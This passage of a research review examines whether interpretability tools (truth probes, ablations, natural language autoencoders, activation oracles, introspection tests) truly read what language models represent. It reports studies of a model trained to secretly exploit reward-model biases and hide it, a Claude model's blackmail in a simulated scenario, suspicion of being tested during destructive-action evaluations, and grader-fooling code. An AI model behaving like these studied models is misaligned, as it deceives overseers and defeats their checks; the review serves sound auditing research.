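In the preprint *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a truth probe the model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively, and they read its activations with the probe that Bürger and colleagues had corrected to handle negated statements. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

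They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and by how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the balance between the answers "True" and "False". Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, which is a small overlap, though chance would produce fewer than one.

Removing features gave similar results. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 54 features that ranked high on both lists, 27% of the model's answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign that it had broken down.

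The gap is smaller in the fairer comparison, where they chose the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features. Some advantage for the shared features was to be expected, since they were chosen partly because the output was sensitive to them. But sensitivity doesn't explain the whole gap, because features chosen for sensitivity alone flipped only about 5%.

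The model does use what the probe reads, despite what the title suggests. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and removing a different set of 16 features, chosen by how active they were as well as how closely they matched the probe, flipped 17.6%. The angle between a feature's direction and the probe's was not enough to identify the important features.

It is less clear that the shared features represent truth. Gemma answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements before any intervention, so it was following the instruction to deceive rather poorly. Removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. We would expect this if the features represented truth, but also if they merely made the word "True" more likely. An experiment in which the model answers "A" for some true statements and "B" for others could distinguish these two explanations.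 The results come from one layer of one model on one task, so we can't yet conclude much about truth probes in general.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model's activations may contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a probe on ordinary causal questions, then applied it to 80 questions whose prompts contradict common sense, such as by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, the probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

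Three interventions on Qwen2.5-7B had different effects. The first removed the main direction along which activations differ between a question and its reverse (whether A causes B, and whether B causes A). This reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions by 96%. The second changed the amount of that direction in the activations, which didn't reliably change the model's answers. The third copied in the whole activation from a comparable common-sense question, which corrected 57% of the answers that had been wrong.

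Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction, but that the direction alone can't flip the answer. The 96% is limited evidence that the model uses it. They chose the direction because it captures how paired prompts differ, so removing it was bound to give the rest of the model more similar inputs for the two prompts, whatever that difference was. When they instead erased everything a linear probe could read about the correct answer, the difference in predictions fell by only 22%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from something other than the answer, perhaps word order.

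The success of copying the whole activation is also limited evidence, because the experiment may only have copied an answer. The activation was copied in at layer 27 of a model with 28 layers, at the last token of the prompt. At that point, the activation from the other question more or less contains the word the model is about to output.

The best evidence that Qwen2.5-7B could use the information is that its score rose from 0.263 on the plain yes-or-no question to 0.988 when it had to choose between two options, one with an arrow from cause to effect and one with the arrow reversed. A model that fails to use information in one format may therefore still use it in another. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the question format partly gave away the labels in their main experiment. Probes trained on one template averaged only 67% accuracy on others, so the 97% figure may overstate how much the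 activations reveal about causes.

### Readable throughout training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined whether models learn to represent something before they learn to use it. The study used the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. It tested six model sizes at eight points each on four families of tasks. For each of the 48 combinations of size and point in training, it compared steering along the probe's direction with steering along random directions.

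The probes worked almost perfectly from the earliest copies, with AUROCs of at least 0.99 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The models' own answers took far longer to become informative. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the end of training. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations. It pushed the model away from the right answer in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and towards it in one.

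These results don't show representations becoming causal, although Xun wrote in the subtitle that they become readable "before they become causal". The one helpful case appeared at step 8,000 and was gone by step 16,000. Chance could explain it, since we would expect about two of the 48 comparisons to cross the threshold of two standard deviations by chance. The four harmful cases are harder to attribute to chance because they all came early.

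Near-perfect reading at step 1,000 may also be weak evidence of what the models had learned. As with the film-review probe, a probe can read a prompt's wording from a network that has learned almost nothing, and Xun's earliest copy was already partly trained, so it can't serve as an untrained control. The steering results are also limited, because the measurement noise in the two largest models was greater than the largest effect found anywhere in the study.

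Xun fixed the hypotheses and decision rules in advance, and reports that both main hypotheses were indeterminate and that a replication on two OLMo-2 models was weak. This openness makes the null results easier to believe. However, they cover only one simple kind of steering, at one layer, along the probe's own direction. Both Haufe and colleagues and Emneby and colleagues give independent reasons to distrust that direction.

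### Directions that do change behaviour

Other directions pass these tests. Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* in 2023 that shifting activations along a truth direction made a Llama model treat false statements as true, and vice versa. Directions found by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones generalised about as well as other probes but had more effect on the model's output. We would expect this from the neuroimaging example, because a classifier trained for accuracy can put weight on directions that only help it cancel noise.

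This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it rules out the possibility that later layers ignore the direction. But as in the Gemma study, the direction could represent either that a statement is true or that the model is preparing to say so.

In an unusually well-controlled ablation, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*) studied models trained on both images and text. They took the difference between the average representations of text and images, then removed this direction while the models solved problems stated entirely in words. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following navigation instructions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6.

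The evidence rules out several other explanations for this result. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect, and neither did directions that removed an equal amount of the activation. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a similar model trained only on text, lowered its navigation score by only 2 points. Zhang and colleagues also found the direction without using navigation problems, so it wasn't fitted to that task. They claim only that the model uses representations that training on images introduced or strengthened, not that it pictures a scene.

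The same study found a case like BERT's phrase boundaries. Two of the models have separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them. Probes could read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but no ablation there damaged spatial reasoning without also damaging much else. Removing one direction from the generation pathway damaged mainly spatial reasoning.

In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions in a Claude model that correspond to concepts such as desperation. Steering the model along these directions changed its behaviour, including how often it resorted to blackmail in a simulated scenario. The directions are therefore more than labels a researcher attached to the text, though the experiment doesn't show whether the model feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues report similar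 effects from swapping one concept for another in Claude.

Adding a desperation direction to a model's activations might make it more likely to blackmail someone even if that direction is hardly active in ordinary runs. The effect of adding it therefore doesn't show that desperation explains blackmail in those runs. A researcher could test this by finding ordinary runs in which the model commits blackmail and the direction is already strongly active, then repeating them with the direction reduced. If the blackmail continued, something else would have to explain it.

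### States the model never enters

Interventions can also mislead. Suppose the component of the activations along a direction ranges from −3 to 3 in ordinary text, and a researcher adds 20 to it. The later layers have never processed such an activation, so their response may be unrelated to how they respond to values between −3 and 3.

Ablation can also push an activation outside its familiar range. If the component is usually between 40 and 44, setting it to zero is a drastic change. Replacing it with its average, 42, keeps the activation in a familiar range while still removing the information about how this text differs from others.

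Patching uses values from real runs, but it can still mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed that a patch can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second, but it is always 0. The model computes its answer elsewhere.

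Now let v point halfway between the two, so that v = (0.71, 0.71). A probe along v separates true statements from false ones perfectly because their first numbers differ. Patching along v from a true statement (1, 0) into a false one (−1, 0) adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). This changes the second number from 0 to 1, a value it never takes without patching, and the later layers respond to it. If the model then answers "True", the patch looks like a complete success, even though the model never used v to judge a statement.

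Patching each number separately exposes the illusion. Patching the first has no effect because nothing in the model uses it, and patching the second has no effect because it is the same in both runs. Makelov and colleagues found illusions of this kind in real language models, including in experiments on how models recall facts.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that explanations most people would consider correct can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so rejecting everything that meets it would discard good explanations along with bad ones. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

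The reply weakens the definition of an illusion more than it weakens the warning. Researchers can check whether patching has created an activation the model never produces, such as (0, 1), without settling what counts as an illusion. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk in their birth-year experiment by copying only values that occur in real runs. But in the two-number example, the component along v was also copied from a real run, and the resulting activation was still new. Researchers therefore have to check the whole activation, and when it has several thousand numbers, deciding whether it looks normal is hard.

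### Causes that ablation misses

Redundancy produces false negatives, in addition to the false positives that Makelov and colleagues describe. Suppose a model has two copies of the representation "this is a test" and refuses a request if either is active. Ablating either copy alone changes nothing. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the representation played no part in the refusal, although ablating both copies would end it.

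Language models do contain such backups. In the 2022 paper *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 chooses the right name to complete a sentence that mentions two people. When they disabled the attention components that copy the name into the answer, other components took over part of the copying. Zhang and colleagues found signs of a backup in Emu3, one of the image-and-text models they studied, where ablations in the early layers and in the last ones hurt almost exactly the same tasks. They take this to mean that the model keeps two copies of the spatial information.

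So a null result from ablation is weakest where it matters most to safety researchers, when they want to conclude that a model did not act on some thought. Repeated removal, as in the BERT experiments, finds further copies in the same activation, but it does not remove a copy that a later layer recomputes from earlier tokens.

### Several explanations for the same result

Even if every intervention works as intended, more than one explanation may fit the results. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", and answer "yes" when the first is true and the second is false. It could instead compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer "yes" when either is true. Both methods give the same answer for every input, so the network's answers can't show which one it uses. Ideally, intervening on the intermediate steps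 would.

Causal tests often can't single out one explanation of what a network computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues applied the field's usual causal tests to networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different algorithms passed for the same network. A single algorithm could also match several parts of the network, and a single part could have several interpretations. They leave open whether this matters. Any explanation that passes may be enough for someone who only wants to predict and control a network, but finding out what it is really computing requires stricter tests.

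Sutter, Minder and colleagues went further that year in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Testing whether a network implements an algorithm requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a task they couldn't do at all.

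This has the same problem as the probe that stored every country's capital. The map can recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and produce a new activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires, even if the model doesn't implement the algorithm.

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as single directions, as most of the experiments above do. Sutter and colleagues would answer that this helps only if the model really does represent things that simply, which the causal test assumes and can't establish. I think it is better, or at least more useful, to test the map on new kinds of input, because a researcher can do this without first settling how models represent things. If the map performs the whole computation itself, there is no particular reason to expect it to keep working on those inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*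 likewise argues that we should study which computation a network performs together with how well the explanation generalises and predicts.

In the blackmail case, the direction whose removal ends the refusals could represent either "this is a test" or "this story is contrived", and more ablations on similar scenarios wouldn't show which. One way to distinguish them is to measure the direction when a novelist, who isn't testing the model, asks for help with a contrived plot about an engineer's affair. If the direction is just as active there, "this is a test" is probably the wrong name for it.

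## Translations of activations into sentences, tested against known answers

It is hard to decide whether a single direction means "this is a test" or "this story is contrived", and a verbalizer has to make choices like this in every sentence it writes. A faulty probe usually scores badly on held-out examples, but a faulty description can be as fluent and specific as a correct one, because a language model can fill any gap with plausible text.

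Even a true description may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the activations, as with Goedecke's mind-reader. So researchers need tests where they know the right answer and can control where the verbalizer could have got it.

### How NLA training works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target model, which is the model whose activations they want to read. One copy becomes the verbalizer. It gets a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the starting numbers for one token would normally go. The other copy becomes the reconstructor, which reads the description and outputs an activation. The training then has three parts:

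1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points and summarises what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the pair explains about 30% to 40% of the variance.
2. The verbalizer then describes new activations without any summaries to copy. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation ĥ, and the verbalizer receives the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions that earn a high reward.
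3. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning to predict the original activations from the verbalizer's latest descriptions.

Researchers train the second and third parts together until the pair explains 60% to 80% of the variance. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the explained variance from 38% to 71%. The finished verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so researchers usually read only some positions in a long transcript.

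The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it seem to keep the descriptions in English.

But the warm start also trains the verbalizer to present guesses as thoughts. Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries from the text alone, following a prompt to imagine what another model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Reinforcement learning may correct some of them, but only those that make reconstruction worse.

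### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a false description can pass this test. For example, a letter addressed to "the house where the mayor lives" will reach the right door even if the mayor has moved out, as long as the postman still thinks of it as the mayor's house. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could come to share such mistakes.

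*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a false claim in a description can have little effect on reconstructing the activation. A substitute for the reconstructor had to match each description to the right activation out of 40. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% of the time with versions in which one claim had been made false. Making one claim false increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for swapping in the description of a different activation.

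The false claim added little to the reconstruction error because it moved the reconstruction almost at right angles to the error that was already there. If a reconstruction misses by a distance of 1 and a false claim moves it sideways by 0.05, the new distance is √(1 + 0.0025), or about 1.001. The reward barely changes, so training only weakly discourages the claim.

Squared error also fails to separate some right descriptions from wrong ones. To minimise it, a reconstructor has to output the average of all the activations that fit a description. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 one-eighth of the time each. Both have an average of 0 and a mean squared error of 1, so they receive the same reward.

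*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by modelling the whole range of activations that fit a description. In three families of open models, the method was about as useful as ordinary reconstruction, but invented claims and bad writing increased less during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their own NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or the training method.

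Better reconstruction doesn't always make an NLA more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal a model's hidden knowledge and show when a hint had misled it or when it was making something up. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by changing the method, such as by letting the verbalizer use activations from several layers and positions.

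### Inventions and repeated themes

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had another model check its claims. They report that the NLA made false claims at "a substantial rate", though most were related to the subject of the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a real set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention.

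General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

These patterns support Anthropic's practice of looking for recurring themes, but only for claims about the text. Themes are also easier to guess than details. If the verbalizer guesses from a contrived story that the model suspects a test, it may well make the same guess from nearby activations in that story, in which case ten repetitions are much weaker evidence than ten independent readings.

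Interventions give better evidence that the descriptions relate to the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a prompt for a couplet about a carrot. They took the NLA's description at the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words. They then reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model along the difference. When they steered strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it wrote "mouse" or "house" instead.

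That steering might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem by using an edit that doesn't mention any particular answer. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt says that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gives an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that increased odd answers more than a random direction did. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

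Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn English into directions the model responds to. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original sentence was true, because the reconstructor would also produce a direction from a sentence a researcher made up.

### What the input text already gives away

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether verbalizers reveal anything that isn't already clear from the input text. It covers two methods older than NLAs, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model with no further training, while LIT trains the copy to answer questions about activations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency.

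A plain copy of the model that was given the text but no activations matched or beat the better verbalizer. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the plain copy both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, LIT scored 61% and the plain copy 68%. These tests therefore can't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a language model given the full text would probably do well on all the tests they used to track NLA training, so those tests have a similar limit.

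Li and colleagues then showed that a verbalizer could in principle succeed just by recovering the input text. They trained one model to rebuild the text from activations and gave the rebuilt text to a second model, which answered the questions without seeing the activations. When the first model had the activations for every token, this two-step method matched LIT on most of the tasks.

To test whether the verbalizers' answers came from the target model's activations or from the verbalizers' own training, researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, the person's name was a clue to details such as nationality, and LIT got the country right 72% of the time. In another, the researchers shuffled the details so that the names no longer helped. The verbalizers' answers then matched the original, stereotypical details better than the ones the target model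 had learned. A description of what the target model learned about someone with an Italian name may therefore be the verbalizer's own guess from the name.

When both the people and their details were made up, neither verbalizer got any answers right. Training the verbalizer on similar made-up biographies didn't help. A linear probe averaged 25%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained some of the information. The probe had an easier task, though, because it only had to choose from at most ten labels, while a verbalizer had to produce the made-up word itself. The models were also small, so these results don't show that a modern NLA would fail.

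### Activation oracles on reasoning tasks

An activation oracle, developed by Karvonen and others in 2025, is a verbalizer that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. Researchers can target it more easily than an NLA, but their questions also suggest answers. For example, when asked "Is the model uncertain about something?", an oracle can answer that the model is unsure of its calculations, which is a safe guess for almost any maths problem.

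*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that, in tests with Qwen 3 32B, another model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers too vague or generic to be informative. Many of the specific answers were made up. When Qwen was working on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle's answer described it as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

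The most informative test kept the words the same and changed what the model knew. The researchers wrote a complete and an incomplete version of each puzzle, then inserted the same neutral phrase, such as "That means we only need to", into the model's reasoning about both. They gave the oracle only the activations on that phrase and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. An oracle that could read the model's confusion should have given different answers, although the activations on those few words may not have contained any sign of that confusion.

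A second test used cases where a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer. The oracle's best AUROC at recognising them was about 0.60. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its training examples, so that figure is probably too high.

The oracle did better when it could choose from a list. Given four possible reasons why the model was about to change course, it picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the same few words. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is three answers. The oracle could also detect a weak "pirate" direction in the activations before another model detected anything unusual in the text, which is better evidence that it can read some things the text doesn't show.

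The researchers also tried oracles on Chinese models that give false answers about politically sensitive subjects. An oracle answered at least as well without activations as with them. It was a trained copy of the same kind of model, so it already contained the facts. Running a verbalizer with no activation, or with one from an unrelated text, is an easy control that would catch many such cases.

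### Finding a hidden motive

Auditing games are harder because the auditor has to find the important fact without knowing what to ask about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal what it was doing.

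An auditing agent could talk to the model and use various tools, and it succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Most attempts failed even with an NLA, but this is a clear improvement on a task where earlier methods had relied on searching the training data.

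It is less clear that the NLA read the motive from the activations. The team built the verbalizer from the same altered model, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. An activation might have contained only the idea of an odd recipe, with the verbalizer supplying the explanation. However, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which suggests that the explanation depended on something in the earlier layer.

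An auditor may not care which part of the system supplied the secret, as long as it is true of the model. The source does matter in the blackmail case, because the claim there is about what Opus 4.6 was representing at one moment. A useful control would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from the original Haiku 3.5 as it writes the same recipe. If the descriptions still mentioned reward models, the knowledge must have come from the verbalizer.

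### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A model trained to have one strange motive is an unusually easy test for interpretability tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools help explain behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Their method, CHIVE, first finds surprising behaviour in a model's responses to prompts, most of them from real users. It then varies the prompt to find out which changes affect that behaviour.

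In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code with a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when the code gives 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. So the names "max" and "min" had caused the mistake.

The agent runs several experiments like this for each behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues turn the results into claims that a particular change to the prompt would make the behaviour at least 30 percentage points more or less common. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out those in between. The false claims aren't obviously wrong, because they come from changes the agent considered worth trying. Further checks remove changes that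 altered several things at once, gave results that didn't repeat, or had no clear explanation.

A second agent, the predictor, then reads the transcript and estimates the probability that each claim is true. In some conditions it can also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. It can't run the model on a new prompt or intervene on the model's activations, because that would come close to performing the experiment it is supposed to predict. The table gives the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

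| Predictor | Transcript only | With an activation oracle | With an NLA | With an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini perform considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers included the claims they had removed. It didn't help to allow more calls, show more tokens, or have another model search overnight for better prompts and settings.

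The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 became more likely to say that a change would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones.

A description can help or mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma wrongly described a fragment of machine-generated code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations". The NLA's descriptions kept repeating this idea without mentioning where the code came from. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the fragment alone.

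In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma chose "xqc", copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would not change Gemma's answer. Without the NLA, the predictor had slightly favored the right answer because of where the name appeared in the prompt.

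Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed mainly because their outputs leave out the link between cause and behaviour. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but both were usually already visible in the transcript. The NLA descriptions that the predictor read stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the descriptions at every token raised this to 1.2%.

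This also helps explain why the same kinds of tools do well in auditing games. A planted motive often shows up in the activations as a topic unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a conversation about omelettes. An ordinary word from the prompt doesn't stand out in this way, even when it causes the model's behavior. The activations might not contain the causal link, or they might contain it in a form that current tools don't describe.

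### What the null result covers

The CHIVE result is consistent with the tools' descriptions being true, because a correct description can add nothing for a predictor that already has the whole transcript. The predictor was also a much stronger model than Gemma, so it may have been unusually good at guessing Gemma's mistakes. Reading the transcript may work less well when the model being studied is as capable as the predictor.

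In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations for a tool to find. Researchers also tend to focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than average.

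Another difference is that safety researchers often want to know what a model believed, while CHIVE tests predictions of what would have changed its behaviour. A tool might correctly detect that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction, even if it can't predict the effect of changing the prompt. But Karvonen and colleagues say that this belief is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the restriction without it. Similarly, the suspicion of a test in the blackmail case matters because it may have affected what the model did. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until an intervention supports them.

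A common defence of verbalizers is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. This approach worked when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The idea that the user was really a Russian speaker kept appearing in the NLA descriptions, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

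Karvonen and colleagues tested how much the NLA had added in this case and three others from the NLA paper. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training had ended before the paper appeared, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which could have made the causes easier to guess. Even so, an investigator could have got the same ideas with much less work by asking a language model, and would still have needed other evidence to choose between them.

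### Asking a model about a planted concept

A researcher can also ask the model itself what it is thinking, without training a verbalizer. Again, a plausible answer may have nothing to do with the model's activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) addresses this by inserting a known concept into the model's activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for bread. He then added this direction to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.

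In that conversation, the model is told that a researcher may have injected a thought and is asked whether it detects one. This is a better question than "What are you thinking about?" because a model pushed towards "bread" might complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "bread" without having noticed anything. To succeed, the model has to report an injected thought before it mentions the word, and then identify the concept correctly.

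At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models made no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Some versions trained to refuse less had many more false alarms.

Lindsey tested whether injections simply make models say "yes". Injecting the same directions while asking unrelated questions didn't increase the number of "yes" answers. Random directions were also much harder to detect. Opus 4.1 noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a higher strength, so it wasn't responding equally to every disturbance. Detection also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model seemed to notice the injection in only 2 of 50 trials.

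*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) broadly replicated the result in Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. But the models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". This suggests that a model can detect that something has changed without being able to tell what. A model's report that "something unusual is happening" may therefore deserve more trust than its description of the change.

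Detection also depends heavily on the set-up. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection improved detection in one Qwen model but lowered accuracy in Llama 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. The same paper cites an experiment in which removing the directions involved in refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect how a model has learned to answer such questions, not just what it can detect.

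Planted concepts are also stronger and stranger than most of what a model represents. Noticing one shows that a model's answer can depend on its internal state, but not that the model can explain its ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested that ability more directly by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses. They also trained each model to make the same predictions about the other, using the same data. If a model had special access to its own workings, it should have predicted its own responses better than the other model could. Neither model did, although an earlier study of the same two models had found such an advantage on a narrower task, predicting the effect of hints.

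## Readings taken from released models

Developers usually don't plant a concept or motive in a model they are about to release, so they have no known answer to check a reading against. Anthropic has still used activations to draw conclusions about what its models were thinking during safety tests.

### How often Claude suspects a test

One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude the chance to take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time in this test, although Claude never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

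To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and produced an NLA description for each. Another model graded whether each description referred to a test or only described a task's format or subject. A transcript counted as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions was graded as referring to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the model's 97% of the time. This shows that the model graded the descriptions reliably, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions were true.

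The one-in-50 rule makes the percentages hard to interpret because they depend on how many tokens the researchers picked. If each description had an independent 0.35% chance of a positive grade, about 16% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens, about 29% with 100, and about 3% with ten. Positive grades probably cluster in certain transcripts, so the real percentages would change less than this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the rule is arbitrary and recommend using the percentages only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

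For a coding test, real coding work is a better comparison than claude.ai conversations. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so the difference between real coding work and the test (16%) is much less certain than the difference between claude.ai conversations (1%) and the test. Both flagged transcripts were about designing evaluations, which suggests that the method sometimes flags discussion of evaluations even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

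### What the checks rule out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the measure changes when the model ought to become more or less suspicious. They took the difference in activations between a prompt with a statement that the model is being tested and a matched prompt without it, then steered the model along this direction at every layer. In all six evaluations they tried, steering towards "test" raised the share of flagged transcripts and steering away lowered it.

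This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions depend on the activations. It is weaker evidence about suspicion, because the verbalizer reads one of the layers the researchers altered, and the direction could represent the topic of testing as well as the belief that a test is under way.

In another check, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

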